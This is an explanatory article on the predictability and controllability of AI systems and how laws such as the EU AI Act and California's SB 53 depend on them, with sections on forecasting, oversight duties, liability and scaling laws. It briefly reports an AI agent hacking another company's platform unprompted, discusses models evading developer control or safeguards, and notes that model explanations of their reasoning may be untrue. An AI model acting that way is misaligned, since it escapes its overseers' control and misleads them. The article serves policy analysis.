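# Research on the Predictability and Controllability of AI Systems and Its Role in Regulation

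## What does it mean for an AI system to be predictable or controllable?

The predictability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is how accurately a particular observer can forecast a particular feature of its abilities or behaviour from the information available beforehand. Its controllability is how far people can direct, correct, restrict or stop it, including after it has begun to act. Research on both comes from machine learning, software engineering, statistics and the study of how people work with machines. Regulators follow this research because the people who write AI rules tend to assume that somebody can foresee what a system will do and step in when it goes wrong.

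Both definitions leave open which observer, which feature and which people they refer to. Two experts can disagree about whether AI "is predictable" simply because they have specified these differently.

### How developers make a model

In conventional software, programmers write the instructions that the computer follows, and they can usually trace a surprising result to a line that somebody wrote. Modern AI developers instead collect data that represent the problem and fit a large mathematical function to them, as *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes. The fitted function is the model, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a procedure runs the function on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the gap. It repeats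 this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is whatever comes next. Later rounds of training push the model towards answers that people have rated highly.

The largest version of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Nobody chose their values one by one. Because people can't tell from these values how the model will answer a given question, its developers learn much of what it does by running it and observing its output. NIST, the US government's standards institute, lists dependence on training data and new kinds of failure among the differences between AI and traditional software.

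Fernández Llorca and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre point out that unpredictability affects "frozen" systems, whose parameters no longer change, as well as systems that keep learning while in use. They give two main causes. The training data may contain few examples of some kinds of situation, and the fitted function can return almost any output in those situations. Or the function may fit its examples too closely (overfitting) and make errors on cases that lie between them. In both cases, a tiny change in the input can abruptly change the output. Some models also carry an internal state from one moment to the next, so the same input can produce different outputs at different times.

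### Predictability as a measurable quantity

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou et al., 2023) makes predictability measurable by specifying what is predicted, who predicts it, from what information, and how to score the error.

Predicting an AI system usually means predicting a "validity indicator", a measurable outcome such as whether an answer is correct or safe, or how long it takes, rather than the system's full behaviour. People use generative AI partly to get text or images they could not have produced themselves, so a customer who orders a marketing speech may welcome surprises in the wording. But she wants to know beforehand whether the speech will follow her outline, avoid offensive remarks and persuade the audience.

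For the simplest case, a system without memory that handles one request at a time, the definition of unpredictability is:

$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat{p} \in \mathcal{F}_b} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, S(\hat{p}(V \mid i, s, u),\, v)\,\big]$$

Here the forecast is based on the task $i$, the system $s$ and the user $u$. $V$ is the validity indicator, and $v$ is the value it takes. The forecaster $\hat{p}$ gives a probability for each possible value. $\mathcal{F}_b$ is the set of forecasters that a budget $b$ of data, computing power or time allows, and $S$ scores the forecast against the result. Unpredictability is therefore the average error of the best forecaster within the budget. The full version adds a history of earlier interactions and a horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast reaches.

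For yes-or-no outcomes, $S$ can be the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Someone who always says "50%" scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. When the outcome is partly random, no forecaster can expect to score 0. If a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecast is "70% heads", and its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which more computing power cannot lower. Chatbots normally pick their words partly at random, so some of their behavior is unpredictable in the same way.

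More often, the error depends on the forecaster. Zhou and colleagues imagine six self-driving cars with the same average performance of 62.5%. Car A does badly on winding roads and car B does badly in fog. The performance of cars C and D follows a pattern that involves both conditions, while that of E and F follows no pattern that a simple formula based on fog and bends could capture. Someone who knows only how winding the road is can forecast A's performance well. They would also need the fog report to forecast C and D, and even that would hardly help with E and F. Predictability therefore depends on both the system and the forecaster, and a system that one observer can't predict may be quite predictable to another with better data.

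The paper also reports a test using data from a competition in which AI agents (here, programs that act in a simulated environment) had to navigate to a reward. Forecasts based on the overall success rate of all the agents had a Brier score (a measure of forecast error) of 0.248, hardly better than always forecasting a 50% chance of success. Using each agent's own success rate lowered the score to 0.176, and adding features of the individual task lowered it to 0.148. Three features accounted for nearly all of that last improvement: the reward's size, distance and vertical position.

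The forecaster can be a person, the system itself (many models attach a confidence to their answers) or a separate predictive model. Researchers built a separate model for four versions of GPT-3 on a data-cleaning task. It was slightly less accurate than GPT-3's own confidence estimates, but it could make its forecast before anyone paid to run GPT-3. Rejecting requests with an estimated chance of success below 1% prevented 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. The models are old and the task is narrow, so these figures are best read as proof that the method can work.

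### Three targets of prediction

The same framework covers forecasts of very different things, and success with one of them does not carry over to the next.

One thing people try to predict is *the abilities of a future model*. A company wants to know these before it spends heavily on training. It has no model to test yet, so it must reason from earlier models and from the planned amounts of computation, data and parameters.

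Developers can also predict *the average behaviour of an existing model*. They can run the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, report the share it gets right, and forecast that the share will stay about the same in use. The forecast's accuracy depends on how closely the tasks in use resemble those in the benchmark.

The hardest question is often about behaviour in a single case, such as whether this car will get through the mountains tonight or whether this answer about a drug dose is correct. An average of 62.5% is almost no help to the passenger. Similarly, an insurer can forecast the number of accidents next year quite well without knowing which drivers will have them.

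Forecasts of single cases can be combined into an average, but forecasting single cases from an average requires further information. Anyone who calls an AI system "predictable" therefore needs to specify what can be predicted.

### Controllability and its parts

Controllability also has four parts. *Directing* a system means setting its task and getting it to pursue that task. *Correcting* it means changing its behavior after it makes a mistake, by overriding an output or training the model further. *Restricting* it means limiting where it operates and which tools, accounts and data it can access. *Stopping* it means ending its operation, if possible before it causes harm.

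People can have some of these powers and lack others. A bank can take its chatbot offline in a minute and still struggle to stop it from repeating one wrong answer about overdraft fees. Different people also hold different powers. A passenger in a driverless taxi may be able to press a stop button, but only the company can change how the car brakes, and a pedestrian in front of the car can do neither.

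The international standards use narrower wording. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022), published jointly by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, treats reliability, controllability, explainability and predictability under separate headings. Zhou and colleagues paraphrase its definition of predictability as a property that lets people make reliable assumptions about the outcome. That wording doesn't specify who makes the assumptions or how to measure their error. The formal account specifies both, but it sets no limit on how large the error can be for an assumption to count as reliable.

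ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), or TS 8200, takes its definition of controllability from ISO/IEC 22989, which defines it as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. The system must make its state visible to the controller, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A machine with a working stop button meets only the second condition if nobody can see its state. TS 8200 uses the term "out of control state" for an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or execute workable instructions. Possible causes include a broken connection and a security breach, neither of which depends on the system being intelligent.

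Two differences from the definition at the start of this section matter. In TS 8200 the controller may be a human "or another external agent", so a system that only another machine can stop would count as controllable, whereas the definition used here asks what *people* can do. And "intervene" covers very unequal powers, from pulling a plug to changing a goal. (Control theory, a branch of mathematics, uses the same word for something stricter: whether suitable inputs can drive a system from any state to any other.)

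TS 8200 also treats a controllable AI system as two connected systems, one that does the AI work and one that makes control possible. Much of the control system lies outside the model, in logs, permissions and switches, so inspecting the model alone is not enough to determine whether anyone can control the AI system.

### How the two properties come apart

All four combinations exist, and none of them needs advanced technology.

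| | People can stop or redirect it | People cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour is easy to foresee** | An electric kettle | A firework rocket after lift-off |
| **Behaviour is hard to foresee** | A chess program that outplays its user | A party balloon that a child lets go on a gusty day |

The chess program is the most written-about example. Yampolskiy (2019) notes in *Unpredictability of AI* that the developers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which move it would make at each turn. They could foresee only that it would play to win, so the result was fairly predictable to them even though the moves were not. The program was also controllable in the sense that anyone in the room could have cut the power.

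Yampolskiy generalises this into a proof, though it works only for an unaided forecaster. Suppose that a person could accurately predict every decision of a system smarter than any human. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be just as smart, which contradicts the assumption. But a mediocre player who runs a copy of the chess program on a second computer can often predict its moves exactly without becoming a grandmaster. Yampolskiy also grants that statistical forecasts can still beat chance. The argument still implies that a person supervising a more capable system without such aids should not expect to foresee its individual steps.

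A system can be predictable without being controllable. A physicist can predict a rocket's path closely but cannot call the rocket back once it is lit. The prediction helps only before launch, when someone can still decide not to light the fuse. Similarly, once a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies, however well the developer understands the model.

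Predictability and controllability do support each other, though. TS 8200 defines control as comparing a system's output with the expected output and acting on the difference, so a person who does not know what to expect can still shut the system down but will not know when to. Restricting a system can also make it predictable. Zhou and colleagues define a "validity envelope" as the largest range of situations in which a system's performance meets a set minimum and the error in forecasting that performance stays within a set limit. For car B, that range would be clear days, so people could rely on the car if it were kept off the road in fog.

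### Explainability and reliability

A system is explainable if people can be given the reasons for its output, usually after the event. If a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, an explanation gives the customer the reason. If the failure had been predictable, the sender could have used a van instead. A system can be explainable without its errors being predictable. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a program that is meant to sort pictures into cats and dogs but always answers "cat". Its behaviour is easy to explain, but predicting which answers will be wrong requires knowing which pictures show dogs, which is the problem the program was supposed to solve. Conversely, a forecaster can learn from test results where a model tends to fail without knowing why. Controllability does not require explanations either, and ISO/IEC TS 8200 notes that it can matter precisely when the underlying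 technique cannot provide full ones.

Reliability means that a system consistently does what it should. A perfectly reliable system is predictable, but so is a system that always fails. Between these extremes, a more reliable system can be less predictable. In the navigation competition, one agent was more accurate than another but much harder to predict. Which is preferable depends on the use. If a person can take over the difficult cases, a weaker system with known limits may well be the better choice. A system can also be reliable but impossible to control, like the firework.

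### Findings, standards and rules

Suppose testers report that car B completes nearly all its journeys on clear days but few in fog. This is a *finding of fact*. Better tests could overturn it, and an engineer's opinion on it deserves more weight than a passer-by's.

Judging whether the car is safe enough also requires a *standard of acceptable risk*. Somebody has to decide how many failed journeys are tolerable, for whose benefit and at whose risk. Zhou and colleagues' definition of the envelope includes a minimum performance and a maximum error but does not give a value for either, and they list how to tell when a system is "predictable enough" among the open questions. Under TS 8200, business requirements similarly determine how much a system's condition may vary and still count as stable.

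A *binding rule*, such as "No one may operate this car in fog", also has an issuer with the recognised right to make it, people who must obey it, and consequences if they do not. A government can agree with every finding and with the standard and still issue no rule, perhaps because enforcement would cost too much.

Liability law, which decides who pays for harm, shows how much depends on the choice of standard. Fernández Llorca and colleagues contrast two standards. Under a standard of care, the victim of an accident with a robot must show that somebody was negligent. Under a standard of safety, the victim must show that the robot lacked the safety that the public is entitled to expect, however careful its maker was. A victim can therefore lose under the first standard but win under the second on the same findings.

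The word "standard" is also ambiguous because it can mean a document like those published by ISO and IEC. The European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 22989 word for word in 2023 and required their national members to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. That requirement applies to the standards bodies, and a company that follows the text must still meet all its legal duties. BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), the British edition, states that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

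## Why would a regulator need evidence on these two properties?

Under laws on AI, legal consequences depend on how predictable and controllable a system is. A court deciding on compensation may need to know what a developer could have foreseen. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires the makers of some systems to provide forms of human control that may not be achievable. Other texts name a specific danger, such as a model that evades its developer's control, and somebody has to find out whether a given model poses it. Authorities must also be able to check whether companies comply, and for some requirements nobody yet knows how to do this.

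### What a developer could have foreseen

Negligence law does not require anyone to guard against a danger that no reasonable person would have anticipated, so a case often depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. Foreseeability can also matter in product liability, where the standard is the product's safety rather than its maker's care. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe a mainly American doctrine under which a product can be defective if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided or limited foreseeable risks of harm. Foreseeability matters much less under strict liability, because whoever runs a dangerous activity must pay when that danger causes harm, however careful they were.

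Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's argument that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. Victims would then often lose in court because nobody could have foreseen the error. But whether a harm is foreseeable depends heavily on how it is described. The maker of a delivery robot may be able to predict that the robot will hit some pedestrians at dusk without being able to predict which ones. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may foresee general categories of risk even when it cannot predict particular outputs.

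Research can show which categories a developer could have forecast with the methods of the time. In law, "reasonable" limits how much effort a developer is expected to put into forecasting, much as the forecaster's budget does in Zhou and colleagues' definition of unpredictability. Once someone publishes a way to anticipate a particular failure with few resources, a developer that ignored it will struggle to argue that the failure was unforeseeable.

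Outside evidence matters because companies have a reason not to monitor their own systems closely. Reed and colleagues point out that a company that monitors its system very little can plausibly claim ignorance, while careful monitoring produces a record of what it knew. A legal test of what the company *should* have known weakens this incentive, but only if someone outside the company can show what it could have known.

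Under Article 9 of the AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" AI system must consider foreseeable risks before any harm occurs. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and high-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, lending and critical infrastructure. The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, current to 27 July 2026, requires a process for managing "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of the system's intended use. The provider must also estimate the risks under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It must then reduce the risks until what remains is acceptable, but the article gives no figure for an acceptable level.

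The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), a law firm's guide, lists the term among several that the Act leaves undefined or defines in a way that raises as many questions as it answers. The definition helps little because it explains foreseeable misuse in terms of foreseeable behaviour. It also covers interaction with other AI systems, so a company that sells a purchasing agent (an AI system that carries out a series of actions with little human approval) apparently has to anticipate how the sellers' agents will respond.

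Article 9 also requires tests before the system goes on sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". For example, the provider of a system that reads medical scans might have to state in advance that the system may miss at most two tumours in a hundred. According to *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), from the German association of electrical engineers VDE, a new European standard, EN 18228, turns the article into a structured process. Such a process sets out which steps a company should take, but the forecasts still have to come from tests and experience.

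Phoebe Moore, who represents European trade unions on the committee that writes standards for the Act, doubts that such forecasts are possible. In the Institute for the Future of Work's *Inside the Black Box* (2025), she notes that the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and argues that nobody can quantify a risk when the hazards are unpredictable and arise in unknown future environments. Her argument holds for hazards that nobody has imagined, but testers can often estimate how frequently a known kind of failure occurs, as insurers do with accidents. Article 9 also requires providers to evaluate further risks that come to light after the system is on the market, which helps when the first failures are small enough to learn from.

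### Whether the required control is possible

Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Neither this article nor Article 9 binds providers yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The table lists the duties on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the factual assumption behind each duty, and the kind of evidence that would support that assumption. The assumptions and evidence are an interpretation, as the Act does not list them. A "deployer" in the Act is an organisation that uses the system.

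| Duty | What it assumes | Evidence that would support the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1): people can "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use | Problems become visible while there is still time to act | Trials that compare how fast overseers respond with how fast harm follows |
| 14(2): oversight prevents or minimises risks, including under foreseeable misuse | Overseers reduce the harm that other safeguards leave | Rates of harm with and without overseers |
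| 14(3): measures match the risk, autonomy and context, and the provider builds them in or leaves them to the deployer | The provider knows how deployers will use the system | Records of real use, and tests at deployers' sites |
| 14(4)(a): overseers understand its capacities and limits and can detect anomalies | Someone knows the limits, and abnormal behaviour looks different from normal behaviour | Tests of where the system fails, and the share of planted faults that overseers notice |
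| 14(4)(b): overseers remain aware that people over-rely on machines | Awareness makes their judgement more independent | Experiments with deliberately wrong recommendations |
| 14(4)(c): overseers interpret the output correctly | The output has a stable meaning that people can learn | Checks that answers with "90% confidence" are right nine times in ten, and that users read them that way |
| 14(4)(d): overseers can decline to use the system, or override or reverse its output | They have the time and authority to do so, they know when to do it, and the effects are reversible | Records of overrides and of how many were right, and trial reversals |
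| 14(4)(e): overseers can intervene or halt the system "in a safe state" | The system obeys, and a safe state exists and is within reach | Stop drills in every mode of operation, including with a broken connection |
| 14(5): two people separately confirm a remote biometric identification | They do not both make the same mistakes | Error rates of single checkers and of pairs who work separately |

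The last duty has an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

The duty to detect anomalies can require overseers to look for patterns across many outputs. For example, a system that an employer uses to rank job applicants might mark down people with career breaks. An overseer who reads one ranking at a time will probably see nothing odd, since the pattern only appears across hundreds of rankings. The provider would need to show that overseers can detect both such patterns and strange individual results.

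An explanation on the screen is weak evidence that overseers interpret the output correctly. Reed and colleagues note that a language model will give a plausible account of its reasoning on request, but that it need not be true. A more informative test would be to change one detail of a job application and check whether overseers who had read the explanation could predict the new ranking.

Stopping the applicant-ranking system is easy, because the employer can go back to reading the applications. Stopping a system that regulates the pressure in a gas network is harder. If it freezes, the valves stay where they are and the pressure may keep rising, so its provider has to show that a safe state exists and that the system can reach it. Halting an agent may not be enough either, because agents can recruit other AI systems as assistants and make payments directly. The assistants may keep running,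 and halting the agent will not bring the money back.

The words "when technically feasible" qualify only the duty to build oversight measures into the system. The basic requirement, that people can effectively oversee it, has no such exception. On a plain reading, evidence that nobody can effectively oversee a certain kind of system would therefore disqualify it from the EU market for any high-risk use. Providers can still argue about how much of each ability listed in Article 14(4) overseers need, since the article requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

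### Whether a named danger is present

Article 55 of the AI Act has applied since August 2025 and covers general-purpose models (models that can perform many different tasks) with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, providers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks they find. Because the protocols and tools must keep up with the science, a test that met the requirement in 2025 may no longer meet it in 2027.

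Independent experts drafted a code of practice for these duties, which companies can sign voluntarily. A provider that does not follow the code, or a European standard once there is one, must show the European Commission some other adequate means of compliance. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that providers must always assess under the code:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
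- loss of control
- offensive use in cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

These are in Appendix 1.4 of the code. Appendix 1.1 lists broader types of risk, which signatories use to identify other risks. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), examples include major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes.

To judge whether a model poses a risk of loss of control, testers need evidence about its capabilities, its usual behaviour and the controls around it. A model that cannot complete a long series of actions unaided is unlikely to escape control, whatever it does in a short test. A more capable model might be able to escape but never try, or it might try and fail because it lacks the necessary permissions.

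California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), concerns "catastrophic risk". The text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as "a foreseeable and material risk" arising from a developer's model. Under the threshold given in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

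The model must also do one of three listed things. The first is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

Both the conduct and the scale of harm matter. As an example of behaviour that might be criminal in a human, Reed and colleagues cite press reports from July 2026 that an OpenAI agent had hacked another company's platform on its own. Such an incident is evidence of evasion, but it is not enough to establish a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Someone still has to judge whether similar behaviour, perhaps by a more capable model or against a more sensitive target, could foreseeably injure dozens of people.

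SB 53 also requires developers to report certain incidents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, these include a loss of control that causes injury or major property damage, and a model "deliberately evading developer safeguards". The developer has 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or comparable harm. To classify an incident, the developer may have to work out whether a safeguard broke down or the model worked around it, and the two can look alike at first. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, describe loss of control as a matter of degree, since a developer that regains control within an hour faces a different problem from one that cannot regain it at all.

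### Whether an authority can check compliance

All these duties depend on somebody checking whether companies meet them. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, states that "A requirement that cannot be checked will not provide effective protection." If an authority cannot distinguish a company that complies from one that only claims to, the honest company bears the cost of complying and the public gains little. The researchers conclude that developers must design AI systems to be "regulatable", so that experts can verify whether the systems meet the rules.

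The researchers test the idea on two checklists that public bodies can use when they buy AI systems. One is Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the government has amended three times since 2019. The other is the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box*, which drew on 200 stakeholders and on pilots in the UK and Brazil. They assume that enough qualified experts are available, so any gap they find comes from the state of the science rather than a shortage of experts.

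The Canadian directive requires data that are "relevant, accurate, up-to-date", and experts can already check a good deal of this by looking for mislabelled items and measuring how often the people who labelled the data agreed with one another. But they don't know how to use the results to predict how a system trained on the data will behave. If labellers disagreed about some percentage of a set of traffic images, for example, nobody can say what this implies for the safety of a car trained on them.

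Once someone has chosen a measure to monitor, raising an alarm when its values become unusual is fairly easy, but with many measures, false alarms can overwhelm the engineers. Early signs of trouble are also hard to spot in a system that keeps learning while its score stays high. The researchers say that certifying the situations in which a car can drive safely is an active area of research. This is close to what Zhou and colleagues call a validity envelope.

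For high-risk decisions, the Canadian directive requires that "the final decision must be made by a human". An inspector can confirm that a person signs each decision, and current methods are reasonably good at flagging uncertain cases for that person to review. But nobody has yet worked out how to hand control safely from a machine to a human in an emergency on the road.

Some of the gaps are not technical. Both checklists call for a "meaningful explanation" of a decision, but the kind of explanation that is meaningful after a refused loan may not be meaningful after a medical error. If someone thinks that a voice-based Covid test was wrong, an ordinary Covid test would help them much more than an account of the voice features that led to the result.

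Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared policy documents from the EU, the US and China with the technical tools that they would require. They divide the missing research into four areas:

- *Data*: for example, how to detect sensitive or copyrighted material in a training set.
- *Compute* (computing power): rules required companies to report large training runs, but no method existed to verify whether such a run was taking place.
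- *Models*: for many risks that developers were supposed to evaluate, no evaluation existed.
- *User interaction and output*: for example, how to recognise AI-generated content that carries no watermark.

Reuel and colleagues describe three tasks for which governments need technical experts: informing priorities, turning them into concrete requirements, and enforcing those requirements. The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the need for expertise in setting requirements. Engineers at the US aviation regulator did not fully understand the flight-control software later implicated in two crashes. They classed it as low-risk, so it escaped closer scrutiny. Their example of enforcement is a proposed EU directive on AI liability, which the Commission has since withdrawn. It would have made developers liable for foreseeable harm that resulted from a failure of care. Somebody would have had to examine the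 developer's technical records to decide whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the developer had followed good practice.

Since 2024, progress has been more visible on turning priorities into requirements than on the tools. The EU code of practice now names specific risks, and EN 18228 breaks risk management into steps, but in the US, President Trump revoked the executive order that Reuel and colleagues had analysed. As for the tools, Reed and colleagues still described correcting autonomous systems as a research topic in July 2026. They add that the UK data protection regulator's AI guidance covers only systems that predate generative AI.

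Reed and colleagues also warn about requirements that are easy to check. A regulator can confirm that a company ran tests and filed its documents without judging the quality of either. These steps improve safety only if the regulator correctly predicted which processes would prevent the harm. A requirement must be checkable to provide protection, but that is not enough, and a regulator that values checkability too highly may end up with rules about paperwork.

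### Regulating outcomes instead

A regulator can avoid many of these difficulties by specifying the result and holding the company responsible for it, however the system works. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, takes roughly this approach. The organisation that decides why and how to process personal data is responsible for following the law's principles and must demonstrate that it does. Reed and colleagues conclude that the GDPR gives an organisation no basis for escaping liability by blaming an autonomous system.

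The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. It then recovered debts from them in ways that did serious long-term damage. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the cause was a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument and held that whoever deploys a decision-making system and uses its output takes on responsibility for the result.

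Reaching that conclusion did not require a theory of the model's behaviour. The authority had made the decisions, the victims were identifiable, and comparing groups of applicants could reveal the discrimination. Many cases of fraud, unfair lending and misuse of data are like this. In such cases, an outcome rule is often better than a detailed rule about the technology, because it still applies when the technology changes and a company gains nothing from understanding its own system badly. The rule came too late to spare the Dutch families, but money can repair some of the harm.

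Outcome rules are less absolute in practice than on paper. Regulators often issue guidance and treat companies that follow it leniently, as Reed and colleagues observe, and they find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures by a well-run company. The effective standard is then closer to "due diligence", so it again matters what the company could have foreseen and prevented.

Penalizing a company after the fact fails when the harm is irreversible. A fine cannot undo the release of a biological weapon. A company also cannot pay damages beyond its assets and insurance, so the threat of liability does not fully reflect the largest harms. A regulator who wants to prevent an incident on the scale described in SB 53 needs some evidence about the model beforehand.

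Outcome rules and liability also work badly when nobody can trace the cause of a harm. One company may train a model, another adapt it, and a third deploy it, without any of them knowing all its risks. Reed and colleagues point out that harm can result from the interaction of choices that were each reasonable. They also describe how trading agents from several firms, built on similar models, could adopt the same strategy and destabilise a market without the firms agreeing to it.

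Lawmakers can make it easier for victims to win their cases. Fernández Llorca and colleagues discuss proposals to reverse the burden of proof or to presume a defect unless the producer disproves it. Strict liability goes further, but the victim still has to link the harm to a risk for which the defendant is responsible. If an agent's behaviour varies from one occasion to the next, a regulator that proves a breach learns little about whether it will happen again. The regulator can penalise the company for that breach and still not know what to tell other companies to avoid.

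## How well can researchers predict what the next model will be able to do?

Forecasts that extrapolate from earlier models can be very accurate for the next model's average error on ordinary text. They are much less reliable for its performance on particular tasks, which is mostly what a regulator concerned about cyberattacks or loss of control needs to know.

### Scaling laws

A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is 0.69 if that probability was a half and 2.3 if it was a tenth. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text that they kept out of the training data.

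Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The average loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the parameters, the data and the computation together, and it hardly mattered whether a network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. A common version is:

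$$L(C) = L_0 + a\,C^{-b}$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and $L(C)$ is the trained model's loss. $L_0$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, since no model can fully predict what people write next. The rest, $a\,C^{-b}$, is the reducible loss. Both constants are positive; $a$ sets the size of the reducible loss, and $b$ sets how fast it shrinks as $C$ grows.

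Suppose $b$ is 0.05. Ten times as much computation multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times as much cuts it by about 21%, and halving it takes roughly a million times as much.

The exponent depends on the formula. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.050, but they fitted a curve without the floor $L_0$, so their 11% applies to the whole loss. Most researchers who leave out the floor get a similar value, according to the survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives exponents of 0.155 to 0.178 for the later "Chinchilla" law, which includes a floor. With those values, ten times the computation cuts the reducible loss by 30% to 34%, and halving it takes only 50 to 90 times as much. Two curves can therefore give similar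 predictions for existing models but different ones for much larger models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because its slope can differ from one range to another.

Extrapolating from smaller models can predict a larger model's loss well across several orders of magnitude of computation. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, using a curve fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The forecast was very close to the actual loss. Outsiders cannot repeat the forecast because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or the computation used to train it.

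### How smooth progress can produce sudden abilities

Few people care about a model's loss as such. They want it to complete a task, and many tasks fail if a single step goes wrong. If a task has 50 steps and each succeeds independently with the same probability, the chance of completing the task is that probability raised to the power of 50:

| Success per step | Success on all 50 steps |
|---|---|
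| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% |

Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% therefore takes the model from almost certain failure to success in most attempts. At 90% per step, a tester who ran the whole task 100 times would still have about a 60% chance of seeing no success at all, and might reasonably conclude that the model lacked the ability. (The calculation assumes that the model never repairs a mistake. Agents often can, which makes long tasks easier than the table implies.)

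An 11% cut in average loss would not by itself reduce the error rate on a step from 10% to 1%. But the average covers all kinds of text, and errors on one kind of step can fall much faster than the average, or not at all.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares predicting a model's specific abilities, rather than its overall performance, to forecasting the weather for a single day, which is harder than forecasting it for a season. Its clearest example is three-digit addition, where versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. Over the same range of sizes, the loss fell smoothly.

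Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, also describe how scaling laws speed up the building of large models by making it less risky for developers to invest in them. A company can be fairly confident that a large model will be better in general, but not nearly as confident about which harmful abilities will come with the improvement.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

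In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases like the addition example. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it.

One of their cases also shows how experts can misread a failure. On the Word in Context test, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google later used about eight times as much computation to train PaLM, which has the same basic kind of architecture, and PaLM beat chance. The scale at which an ability appears can also differ between models. GPT-3 began to do simple arithmetic at about 2 × 10²² training operations, whereas Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³.

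Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came from the scoring. If a test gives one point for a completely correct sum and nothing otherwise, a steady improvement on each digit produces a sudden rise in the score, as in the table above. When they gave partial credit for each correct digit, GPT-3's progress became smooth. When they used many more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the model ranks the right answer first.

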